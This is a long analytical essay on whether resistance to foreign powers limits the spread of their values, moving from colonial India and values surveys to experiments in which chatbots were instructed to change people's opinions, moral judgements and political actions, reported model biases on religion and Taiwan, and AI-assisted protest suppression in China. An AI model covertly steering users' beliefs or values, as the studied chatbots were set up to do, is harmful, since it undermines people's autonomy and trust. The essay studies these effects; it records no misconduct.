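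Hirano compares this with the historian Arnold Toynbee's contrast between Zealots and Herodians, which is based on Jewish responses to Greek culture. Zealots keep to their ancestors' ways and risk destruction. Herodians, named after King Herod, borrow what they need to survive, but their own culture changes greatly and may come to resemble the one they hated. A third response is to exaggerate one's differences from the enemy, sometimes to the point of calling something right because the enemy calls it wrong.

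The concept explains how resistance to foreigners can help spread their practices. Deoband's subscriptions and examinations may be a small example. But whether the concept applies depends on people's motives, which are often unclear. Parents who sent their children to a Western-style school may have hoped to strengthen the nation against the West, or may just have wanted their children to get good jobs.

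In *The Nation and Its Fragments*, Chatterjee (1994) argues that Asian and African nationalists divided their culture into two domains. In the material domain (statecraft and technology, for example), they accepted that they had to learn from the West. In the spiritual domain, which included religion and family life, they claimed sovereignty well before they challenged the colonial state for political power. He therefore objects to treating their nationalism as a copy of the West's.

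According to *The Nation and its Fragments*, a teaching text named after Partha Chatterjee's book, nationalists meant to refashion the spiritual domain but insisted on doing so themselves. This helps explain Indian marriage reform. The British had angered Hindu conservatives by raising the age of consent in 1891. In 1929 Har Bilas Sarda, a member of the Arya Samaj, got a much stricter law through India's mostly elected legislature, setting a minimum marriage age of fourteen for girls. Orthodox Hindus and Muslims objected to that law too, so they can't have cared only about the reformer's nationality.

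People could also defend the spiritual domain without leaving the empire. Cooper describes how the original inhabitants of Senegal's four privileged towns voted in French elections while Islamic courts handled their marriages and inheritances. They valued their rights under French law partly because those rights protected their non-French way of life.

### What India kept and what it rejected

India's constitution kept the British system of a prime minister and cabinet answerable to an elected lower house. By a common estimate, about 250 of its original 395 articles closely followed the Government of India Act of 1935. The colonial penal code stayed in force, and English remained an official language, initially for fifteen years. The constitution even allowed detention without trial, which the British had used against nationalists. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, told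 the assembly that he made no apology for borrowing, because nobody holds a patent on the basic ideas of a constitution.

When India rejected the Crown, it also rejected limits that Britain had placed on applying British principles there. The constitution gave the vote to all adults, whereas the act of 1935 had given it to roughly a sixth of them. It ended separate electorates for religious communities and added a list of enforceable rights, which Britain had declined to include in 1935. It also abolished untouchability, a change Ambedkar had personal reasons to want because he came from a caste that Hindus treated as untouchable.

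Gandhi's followers had hoped for a state built up from self-governing villages, but the constitution only encouraged village councils, in a clause that no court could enforce. K. Hanumanthaiya, a member of India's Constituent Assembly, complained that they had wanted the music of the veena or sitar and had got an English band.

Chatterjee's two domains only partly fit the treatment of religion. India's constitution protected the right to practise and preach a faith, but it let the state open Hindu temples to every caste. In the 1950s parliament banned polygamy among Hindus and gave Hindu women a general right to divorce, while leaving Muslim family law mostly alone. No British government after 1857 had interfered so much with Hindu marriage. Independence therefore made it easier to pass some reforms that the British had avoided for fear of backlash, though Indian reformers had their own reasons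 for wanting them.

India's constitution is good evidence that British practices outlived British rule, but much weaker evidence of what most Indians believed. Provincial legislators chose most of the assembly that wrote it, and only a minority of adults had been able to vote for those legislators.

### Have values converged since 1981?

Surveys show ordinary people's convictions more directly, but they cover only the period after most of the European empires had ended. The World Values Survey has questioned samples of adults in many countries since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev, in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), analysed its data on 406,185 people from 76 national cultures up to 2022. They calculated each country's average answer to forty questions that appeared in all seven rounds, and measured how far apart the averages were.

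Country averages moved apart on 27 of the forty questions. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, including whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified and whether children should learn obedience. On homosexuality, the spread between countries grew by 141 per cent. The set of countries changed from round to round, but Jackson and Medvedev also found divergence among 33 countries that took part throughout the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. In that group, the gap grew between the 1990s and the 2000s, then roughly levelled off.

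Two countries can move apart in several ways, as some of the study's own examples show, so this pattern is not necessarily a worldwide backlash against Western liberalism. The first two rows use a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

| Question | Western country | Other country |
|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Canada: 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong: 0.29 to 0.44 |
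| Is divorce justifiable? | Australia: 0.45 to 0.74 | Pakistan: 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? | Australia: 39% to 18% | Pakistan: 32% to 49% |

People in both Canada and Hong Kong became more tolerant of homosexuality, but the gap between them grew by half, from 0.20 to 0.30, because Canadians changed faster. Pakistanis' views on divorce barely changed, while Australians' views changed a lot. The two countries moved in opposite directions only on obedience, as we would expect from a backlash, but Pakistanis may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the West.

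Across whole continents, the second pattern is the most common for the seven questions with the sharpest divergence. Average support for the more permissive answers rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. When the surveys began, Australians were more likely to value obedience in children than Pakistanis were when first surveyed. So a society could have kept the same views for forty years and ended up much further from the West, because Western values had changed.

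Neighbouring countries also grew more alike. Geographical closeness predicted similar values about twice as strongly in the last round as in the first, and countries with similar religions also tended to share values. People may learn more from their neighbours than from a distant superpower. Whole regions may also be rejecting the West together, but Jackson and Medvedev say their findings don't show how much anti-Western feeling there is.

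One result is some evidence against religious revival as the main cause of the divergence in values. Answers to questions that separate individual freedom from obedience to the group diverged faster than others, but answers to questions that separate religious from secular outlooks did not clearly do so. This is a rough test, because religious movements also campaign about sex and the family.

Cultural differences could also widen without any resistance. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* compares modernisation to water on a seed, which helps whatever is already there to grow. People with more money and freedom may act more fully on values they already had. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* applies the idea to China, where cultural differences between rice-growing and wheat-growing regions widened during forty years of rapid growth. Those differences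 are hard to explain as a backlash against a foreign power. However, the worldwide evidence for the seed theory comes largely from Jackson and Medvedev's study, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

### Europe's new dividing line

The best survey evidence for backlash comes from Europe. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) used surveys from 1990 to 2014 to study "emancipative values", which favour free choice and equal opportunity over authority. Formerly communist countries that joined the European Union moved closer to Western Europe on these values, while a new gap opened between the EU and its eastern neighbours.

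Akaliyski and Welzel trace the gap to rivalry between groups of states. Countries that had lost the Cold War could recover their pride by joining the winners or by finding qualities of their own that they preferred. Rulers of Orthodox and Muslim countries outside the European Union increasingly stressed what set their people apart from the West. As emancipative values became identified with the West, people could show loyalty to their own side by rejecting them. Growing wealth apparently did not prevent this, and Akaliyski and Welzel expected these values to weaken in Russia and Turkey even though output per person there had more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2011.

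This fits the idea of backlash better than the global figures do, because the Union openly tries to promote its values abroad. But it demanded far more legal change from the countries applying to join than from Russia, and the applicants converged with it. They had asked for membership and expected to gain from it, which again suggests that standing and consent matter more than the amount of change. The comparison can't show that rivalry caused the gap, though, because the countries that joined may already have been leaning towards the West, and they received money and legal protections that Russians did not.

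### Education and Western values

National averages can hide large differences within a country. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study in which Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna analysed World Values Survey data on nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70 per cent of the countries, more educated people had values significantly closer to those of Americans. Russians with degrees, for example, were much closer to Americans than less educated Russians. More education did not bring people closer to the values of China, Russia or India, and higher income or social status had no similar link with Western values.

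Muthukrishna thinks this is because school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins. If so, governments that expelled a foreign ruler but kept that ruler's kind of school may have continued to spread some of the ruler's values. The study also can't rule out that people who already lean towards Western ideas stay in education longer. The growth of schooling since 1981 has not brought countries' views on sex and the family closer together. Perhaps it made people outside the West more liberal than they would otherwise have been, but they still didn't keep up with Westerners.

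### How strong a limit has backlash been?

Backlash has strongly limited foreign rule since about 1919, but it was a much weaker limit before then. Rome held most of its provinces for centuries, and the Jewish revolts failed to dislodge it. In the twentieth century nearly all the overseas empires fell, and by 1960 even the colonial powers were unwilling to vote against a general right to independence. War and expense also weakened the empires, so backlash was not the only cause of their fall. The nationalists' success also limited foreign rule more than foreign influence. Nkrumah used "neocolonialism" to describe the position of states that were legally independent but still depended on outsiders economically.

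Backlash has generally been a weak limit on the spread of practices, though sometimes a strong one on particular customs. Independent governments kept the schools, law codes and ministries they inherited and often extended them to people the empire had neglected. Even Iran's revolutionaries kept an elected parliament and votes for women. Resistance has worked best in protecting practices close to religion and the family, where it has often affected who carried out a reform rather than whether it happened.

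The evidence is poorest on convictions, where backlash looks like a modest limit. Judaism survived Roman repression, and Russia's rulers may have turned many of their people against values they associate with a rival. But most of the divergence in the surveys seems to come from Westerners changing their minds while others changed more slowly or not at all. Parents can pass on their beliefs about God, marriage and obedience without joining a movement or thinking much about the West. So a dominant power may fail to change people's beliefs even where nobody is organising against it.

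## Would persuasion by AI weaken national and religious resistance or provoke it?

Earlier dominant powers could seldom argue with their subjects individually, but an AI chatbot can talk privately with millions of people at once, in their own languages, and answer each person's doubts. Recent experiments show that such conversations change opinions, sometimes by a lot. The experiments are much less informative about beliefs people would fight for, or about how people would react if they thought a foreign power was behind the conversation.

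### Do people resist a chatbot because it is foreign?

If national feeling protects people from foreign persuasion, a chatbot from a rival country should persuade them less than one from their own. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst tested this on 403 Americans in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026). Each participant debated a chatbot for three rounds, either about whether national security requires some government surveillance or about whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was "DiscoveryAI", built by an American company, and told the others that it was "ZhengheAI", built by a Chinese company. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model instructed to argue against the participant's view.

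American participants moved about ten points towards the chatbot's side on a scale from 0 to 100, and labelling the chatbot as Chinese made no detectable difference. People who thought they were debating a Chinese chatbot made concessions about as often as the others did. Only ten of the participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin. The label slightly lowered what Liu and colleagues call human-like trust, the belief that a system is honest and cares about its users, but it didn't lower trust in the system's competence.

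The experiment also measured collective narcissism, a defensive pride in one's nation that is quick to take offence. Participants who scored higher on it changed their minds less, whichever label they saw. Liu and colleagues had expected the trait to make people resist the Chinese chatbot in particular, but they found no sign of that. People with this trait may simply be harder to persuade in general, so the result is weak evidence that nationalism protects people from foreign influence.

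The test was also fairly easy for a foreign chatbot. Neither topic involved American pride or Chinese interests, and the description of ZhengheAI didn't suggest that anyone in China wanted to change American minds. A chatbot that argued for China's claim to Taiwan might have met more resistance.

Among people who debated surveillance with the chatbot labelled "Chinese", those who had rated it as more honest and caring moved less towards its position. Liu and colleagues suggest that these participants saw it as an agent with its own loyalties, and so considered whose side it was on, while others treated it as a tool. They found this pattern only after their main prediction had failed, so it may be a coincidence. If it holds up, foreign AI systems could provoke more national resistance as they come to seem more like people.

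### How far can AI move opinions and actions?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, a 2025 review of earlier experiments, found no clear overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Newer models have outperformed humans in direct contests. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in written conversations about British policy. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters, and by 8.2 points more than members of the public. Among people who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI,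 compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with the different human groups.

The AI systems won largely because they could write more, and faster, than the debaters. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its usual advantage might matter less in a sermon or an argument at the dinner table, where nobody can present that much evidence so quickly.

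Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI conversations with campaign advertisements in the United States. Talking with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents by about 20 percentage points, while watching an advertisement raised it by about 13.5. Part of the difference may come from time and attention, since the advertisements lasted a minute at most and the conversations typically lasted seven exchanges. But a government that wanted to spread its values could use AI to have the longer conversation with everyone, which no earlier propaganda office could afford to do.

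Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act on it are rather different tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked with British adults for about seven minutes about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. Those who signed gave their real names and email addresses.

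The instructions that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most extra signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A dominant power trying to spread its values needs to change opinions, while a movement trying to mobilise its sympathisers needs them to act. The experiments therefore give both sides a reason to use AI.

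### Do the changes last?

The main evidence that AI can shift moral judgements for weeks comes from a very small experiment. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement, and had neutral conversations about four others.

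Where participants had started out lenient, their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 about two weeks later. Where they had started out strict, it fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the acts discussed in the neutral conversations hardly changed. Participants also found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them, but people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

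Only 47 participants returned for the second session, and the result for lenient judgements comes from 26 of them. The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, but extreme ratings also tend to drift this way when people give them again. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out, but an experiment this small needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect. It also tested views on everyday wrongs such as nepotism, so it is weak evidence that a chatbot could change what people think God requires.

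Few experiments have followed people for long. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a 2025 University of Waterloo study, had participants discuss free trade and legal markets in kidneys with an older OpenAI model, then measured their attitudes again up to eighteen weeks later. Most of the changes remained after one week. Even eighteen weeks is very short compared with childhood, when people acquire most of their religious and national loyalties.

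### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all of these experiments were about policies or ordinary misconduct. None tested whether Muslims could be persuaded to stop fasting or Hindus to eat beef, and an ethics board would probably object to such a study. Experiments on sacred practices would be the most relevant here, because in many of the historical cases people put up with a great deal until a foreign power interfered with something sacred.

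The participants also argued alone, whereas someone who comes home with new ideas about marriage has to discuss them with parents, friends and perhaps a priest or an imam, who can argue back for years. Parents may also try harder to pass on their beliefs once they notice that a chatbot is teaching different ones. But people who use an AI assistant every day may come to trust it more than they would trust a stranger in a survey, and they will also be able to talk to it for years.

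Most participants were from the United States or Britain, the two modern powers in this history that did most to spread their own values. People whose grandparents lived under colonial rule might be quicker to suspect a foreign machine that offers moral guidance, or they might not, since many of them already use such machines. According to commentary published by Science Media Centre Spain, an experiment with voters in several countries found smaller effects in the United States than elsewhere, which is a slight hint that Americans are harder to persuade.

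A little evidence comes from places with sharper ethnic conflict. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) cites research in Afghanistan in which online discussions moderated by an AI system reduced the anxiety and prejudice that members of different ethnic groups felt about one another. This suggests that AI can soften group loyalties even in a country with a long history of fighting foreign armies. But the AI was helping Afghans talk to other Afghans, not trying to win them over to anyone else's values.

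Religious belief doesn't seem to keep Americans from asking AI for advice. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans and found that more religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often. This seems to be mainly because religious people ask for moral advice more often in general. Most of the believers in the sample were Christians, and people who ask for advice may not follow it. Still, if devout people consult AI more than others do, it has more chances to influence them.

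*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) collects online discussions in which people describe using chatbots for questions about life and faith. One Christian worried about starting "to turn to ChatGPT more than to God". Other users treated a chatbot as a logical authority for judging religious doctrines, and others wanted to keep AI away from questions of meaning altogether. Chatbots apparently weaken some people's reliance on religious authority and make others more protective of it.

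AI could also erode group loyalties without arguing against any belief. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards a more personal focus. A temporary shift may matter little, but it might seldom have time to wear off in someone who talks with a chatbot several times a day.

### Whose values do the models express?

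An AI model can spread values only if it expresses some. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested whether models do so when asked about religious conversion. Posing as a lifelong member of one religion who felt drawn to another, they asked twenty models from American, European and Chinese developers for their thoughts. They covered every ordered pair of fourteen groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gave 3,640 answers. OpenAI's GPT 5.4, itself one of the twenty, scored each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement), and its scores on a sample agreed closely with those of six human raters.

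All the models treated some conversions differently from the same conversions in reverse. On average they encouraged people to become Catholics, Bahá'ís or Sikhs and discouraged them from leaving those faiths. They were least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. This doesn't fit the common view that AI spreads Western secularism. But Israelsen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models over-represent Western secular views on factual questions about religion and morals, so the direction of the bias may depend on the type of question.

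The differences were subtle, since no model urged anyone to convert. Some may be reasonable, because certain religions don't seek converts and a good adviser would mention that. Preferences also varied by model. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, showed the strongest, while Anthropic's Claude models tended to discourage any conversion.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often told people they could combine their old and new beliefs. It described moving from Hinduism to the Bahá'í faith as "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". The human raters rated such answers as strongly encouraging conversion, while the AI judge rated them as discouraging it because the person would keep the old beliefs. The claim that faiths are compatible is itself a religious opinion, though it may sound neutral. A believer whose faith is exclusive, as Judaism was under Rome, might find Gemini's advice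 more offensive than an open argument.

Measurements of national bias are less consistent. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 40 percentage points worse in English than in Chinese. The paper speculates that the company may have tuned its English answers to promote Beijing's position abroad. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) found almost the reverse in an earlier DeepSeek model. About 7 per cent of its answers in simplified Chinese contained state propaganda, against 5 per cent for an OpenAI model, and neither produced more than a trace of it in English. The studies used different questions and models, so both could be right, but results in one language are clearly a poor guide to the answers a model gives in another.

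Models may also spread habits that nobody thinks of as values. In an experiment with 118 Indians and Americans, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that an AI writing assistant moved Indians' essays about their own culture towards Western styles. This shift involved no argument and did not require anyone to intend it. The study describes it as a form of colonialism.

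### Can people organise against influence they can't see?

If people resist more readily when they have someone to blame, AI persuasion could be unusually hard to resist. Millions of people would each have a different private conversation, and many would believe they had reached their new opinions on their own. A preacher could hardly call a boycott against a change his congregation regarded as its own idea. By the time he noticed that fewer young people were coming to worship, some of the people who might have helped him resist would already have changed their minds.

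This argument assumes the influence stays hidden, but hiding it may be difficult. A colonial official could tell villagers one thing and write another in his report, but anyone can put thousands of questions to a public chatbot and publish the answers, as Israelsen and colleagues did. The companies that build the leading models also have famous chief executives, so people who want someone to blame would easily find one.

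DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it favours the other political party. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version also described the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed him with a politician from that party.

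The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. Without a warning, 34 per cent of participants completely gave up the misconception, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the strong warning. The warned participants also wrote more, argued back more, and were less willing afterwards to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

A warning about party bias mattered when a Chinese label did not, possibly because the label only identified where the chatbot came from, while the warning was an accusation that it was on the other side. That is closer to what a nationalist or religious leader would do. The two results may also conflict less than they appear to. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning made a difference of roughly 0.24 standard deviations, which Liu and colleagues' survey measure could have missed because it could only rule out differences larger than about 0.28. But the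 transcripts from Liu and colleagues' study make a difference of that size less likely, because people moved towards the "American" and "Chinese" chatbots at almost exactly the same rate.

An accusation of bias can provoke resistance even if it is inaccurate. In 1857 many Indians believed that the government planned to convert them, although Khan was sure that no such plan existed. A rumour that a foreign chatbot is quietly turning children against their religion would be easy to believe and hard to disprove, and it would probably be true in some cases.

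Exposing AI persuasion is only a partial defence, however. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained after the strong warning. Teng and colleagues cite other research in which biased writing assistants shifted people's views on social issues even after researchers told them about the bias. Knowing that a tool is slanted may not help people much if they keep using it for convenience.

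Partial persuasion might still leave a dominant power worse off. In the hypothetical town discussed earlier, 3,000 people dislike a foreign power's reforms and 30 of them, or 1 per cent, act on it. If an undetected AI campaign wins over 600 people and the same share of the other 2,400 stay active, 24 active opponents remain. If someone exposes the campaign and this cuts its success by 28 per cent, it wins over 432, leaving 2,568 opponents, about 26 of them active. Five more recruits would then make the active opposition larger than it was at the start.

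Suppose instead that the exposure makes people angry enough for 5 per cent of the remaining opponents to act. To keep the active opposition below 30, the campaign then has to leave fewer than 600 opponents, which means persuading more than 80 per cent of the original 3,000. In the contests with expert debaters, AI persuaded 48 per cent of the people who disagreed with it, but they were paid to take part and the conversations were about policy questions. Persuasion as strong as experiments have measured could therefore reduce the number of people who object to foreign influence and still increase the number who act against it. Persuasion that reached almost everyone, or that continued for years, might leave organisers too few people to work with.

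Organisers could also use AI. In the petition experiments, AI was best at getting action from people who already agreed with a cause, and much of an organiser's job has always been to find and rouse such people. With AI, a small religious party could have a patient conversation with every sympathiser in the country, which would have taken Deoband's founders or the Indian National Congress thousands of volunteers. But signing a petition in a paid survey is far easier than joining a boycott or facing soldiers, so AI may help less as the risks rise.

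Even if both sides have AI, the dominant power may have better models, and companies under its laws could refuse to serve a movement it dislikes. The movement could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, or to a rival power's services. If it relied on a rival, opponents could call it a foreign agent.

### Have governments resisted American AI because of its values?

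The United States openly promotes its AI abroad. In 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose complete AI packages for export, from chips and data to models and applications. William Kimmitt, the official in charge of international trade, hoped that global AI infrastructure would be "built on American technology, standards, and values", according to a press release from the International Trade Administration. The agency received 78 proposals. Its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) says that chosen packages may receive diplomatic support, government financing and faster export licences.

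In November the department selected 33 groups, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the groups, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026).

Selling AI to willing buyers isn't imposition, and the programme's main aims appear to be commercial and strategic. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise it on those terms, arguing that the government should use it as economic statecraft and not merely approve deals that companies would make anyway. But opponents abroad could make use of Kimmitt's mention of values. Before the revolt of 1857, many Indians took Mr Edmond's letter calling for a single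 faith as a statement of British policy. Edmond had no authority to state policy, whereas Kimmitt was speaking for his department.

Several governments have taken steps to limit or replace foreign AI, but their motives vary. China's 2023 rules for public chatbots require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or state power. These rules are plainly about values, but they are weaker evidence of backlash, because the Communist Party was censoring newspapers, films and websites long before chatbots existed and would presumably have controlled chatbots whatever Americans built.

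Russia's position looks more like a reaction to the West. At a conference in Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin complained that Western AI models reflected Western ethics and ignored Russian culture, and he said a foreign monopoly on AI in Russia was unacceptable. The Russian companies Sber and Yandex have built their own models. But Russia was also at war with Ukraine, which the West was arming, so Putin had military and economic reasons to want domestic AI. He may have appealed to culture to win support for a policy he would have chosen anyway.

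India and the Gulf states have pursued national ambitions in AI while cooperating closely with American companies. In 2025 the Indian government chose a start-up, Sarvam, to build a model suited to India's languages. India is also one of ChatGPT's largest markets and shows little sign of a popular movement against American chatbots. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain presents its Arabic chatbot as faithful to Islamic and Middle Eastern culture and buys American chips to run its systems. The United Arab Emirates has also developed Arabic models while working closely with American companies.

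Chatterjee's division between a material domain, open to Western technology, and a protected spiritual one fits the Gulf fairly well, since governments there buy the chips but build an Arabic chatbot. This also resembles the borrowing from a stronger rival that Hirano describes, except that these governments are American partners and don't appear to be preparing to resist American power. Even if they had no quarrel with American values, they might build such models for prestige, jobs and better service for Arabic speakers.

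Other restrictions are motivated by security. In early 2025 Australia, Taiwan and other governments barred DeepSeek's chatbot from official devices, mainly because they feared that China would gain access to sensitive data. Such bans are evidence that governments distrust a rival's technology, but not that anyone objects to its moral outlook, since governments would have had the same fear about Chinese spreadsheet software.

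Some of the clearest resistance to the values of American AI has come from Americans. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe President Trump's 2025 order against "woke" AI in the federal government and "QuitGPT", a campaign by left-wing activists that grew partly out of AI executives' political donations. If people will organise against a chatbot they think favours the other party, they could presumably organise against one they think favours another country. But both examples come from a country where people can criticise companies and governments freely, and where politicians had already spent years arguing about media bias. Foreign critics of American AI may find it harder to organise, particularly if their own governments have recently agreed to buy it.

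### Do religious leaders object to foreign AI or to AI itself?

Catholic leaders have prominently criticized AI, but their objections are not a protest against American power. Pope Leo XIV, an American, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Zheng and colleagues note that he has warned against relying on AI as an oracle, and that the Vatican has warned against putting human creations in God's place. Both warnings would apply equally to a Chinese chatbot or one built by Catholics.

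In 2024 Catholic.com, a website run by Catholics, introduced an AI character that it presented as a priest. Within two days, public criticism led the site to remove the character's clerical title. The critics were also Catholic, and they objected to a machine in a sacred role. No foreign power was involved, so the episode is a poor example of resistance to a dominant power, but it suggests how a foreign chatbot might provoke opposition. One that gives Muslims useful tax advice may attract no attention until it offers a ruling on Islamic law.

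Other believers have made AI tools that follow their own religious authorities more closely, such as Magisterium AI, which uses Catholic documents to answer questions. The founders of the independent Kikuyu schools similarly kept most of what the missionaries had brought but took control of the part that mattered most to them.

An independent chatbot may inherit more from the original than an independent school did. Kikuyu parents could choose the teachers, but a small church or a poor country will often have to adapt a model that a foreign company trained, by giving it new instructions and a library of approved texts. Israelsen and colleagues deliberately tested models without such additions, so their results don't show how much of a model's original slant would remain after they were made.

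## Would AI-powered repression weaken resistance or provoke it?

A government that can't persuade its opponents can still try to stop them from acting together. This used to take many people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people and relied on even more informants to watch a country of some 16 million. As CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, pointed out, a government can now use software to read text messages instead of paying people to do it. But people who resent being watched, or whose innocent relatives the police arrest, may join a resistance they would otherwise have ignored.

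### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can reduce protest comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with nearly three million government contracts to see which local police forces had bought facial-recognition systems. Police bought more of these systems in the three months after unrest. One contract, from a city police department in Heilongjiang, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

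Because police buy AI where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make facial recognition look useless, or even like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people turn out but is beyond police control. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and poor visibility helped predict whether an area would see unrest too. They then checked whether the same protest-prone weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

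A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and surveillance cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and public banks didn't either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. Police departments also hired fewer officers a year after buying AI, and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

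The quarter is a rough figure, because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the main analysis. Weather also mostly affects protests that people would call off for a thunderstorm, and someone who believes that God requires him to resist may be harder to deter. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. In MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja calls the technology "effective in chilling unrest", which is fair, since the study counted protests and didn't measure how angry people were.

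Later research on AI and repression has mostly addressed other questions instead of repeating this measurement. In Russia, police first used facial recognition to find people who had already demonstrated. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began intercepting people on their way to protests, according to The Signal (2023). This spares the police from breaking up a crowd, but they have to guess who will protest, which is harder than recognising someone who already has.

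### How many innocent people would the police suspect?

A system that predicts who is dangerous can't avoid mistakes, so someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the police act. If the threshold is low, the police punish many innocent people, who come to resent the government and learn that obedience doesn't protect them, but if it is high, real opponents go undetected. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

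Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 1,000 organisers, and an AI system detects 99 per cent of them. The number of innocent people it flags depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of non-organisers it flags.

| False-alarm rate | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Organisers as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |
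| 0.01% | 990 | about 1,000 | 50% |

Better AI shrinks this source of backlash, though some trade-off remains. Anastasopoulos and Lian use a similar example, with 99 per cent accuracy, to argue that better AI can't solve the problem because real opponents are so rare. They are right that rarity makes false alarms numerous at any given error rate, but that rate can fall. If it falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, about 99,000 fewer innocent people come under suspicion.

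A second check could reduce the number of innocent people flagged. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human analysts become a bottleneck if they have to review every alert. An AI system could read all 101,000 files. If it had the same error rates as the first system and its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, it would clear all but about 1,000 of the innocent people and miss ten more organisers. In practice the mistakes would often be related, since both systems might flag anyone who attends a particular mosque.

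False alarms also accumulate. A system that checks 10 million people daily, with an independent 0.01 per cent chance of error each time, would wrongly flag about 358,000 of them at least once in a year.

People can also avoid suspicion by leaving their phones at home, using coded language or not writing things down. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) found that AI censorship in China became less accurate the more censorship and repression had preceded it, because frightened people reveal less for the AI to learn from. Accuracy fell furthest in crises, when people started saying what they thought, and more data did not easily fix the problem. Today's models understand hints and slang much better than those of 2023, but they still can't analyse unrecorded conversations.

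More accurate AI may reduce anger over punishing the wrong people, but it can't remove anger over punishing the people the authorities meant to punish. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. The officials knew exactly whom they wanted to stop, and the deception still became a scandal. The mutiny at Meerut likewise began after the army imprisoned men who really had refused the drill.

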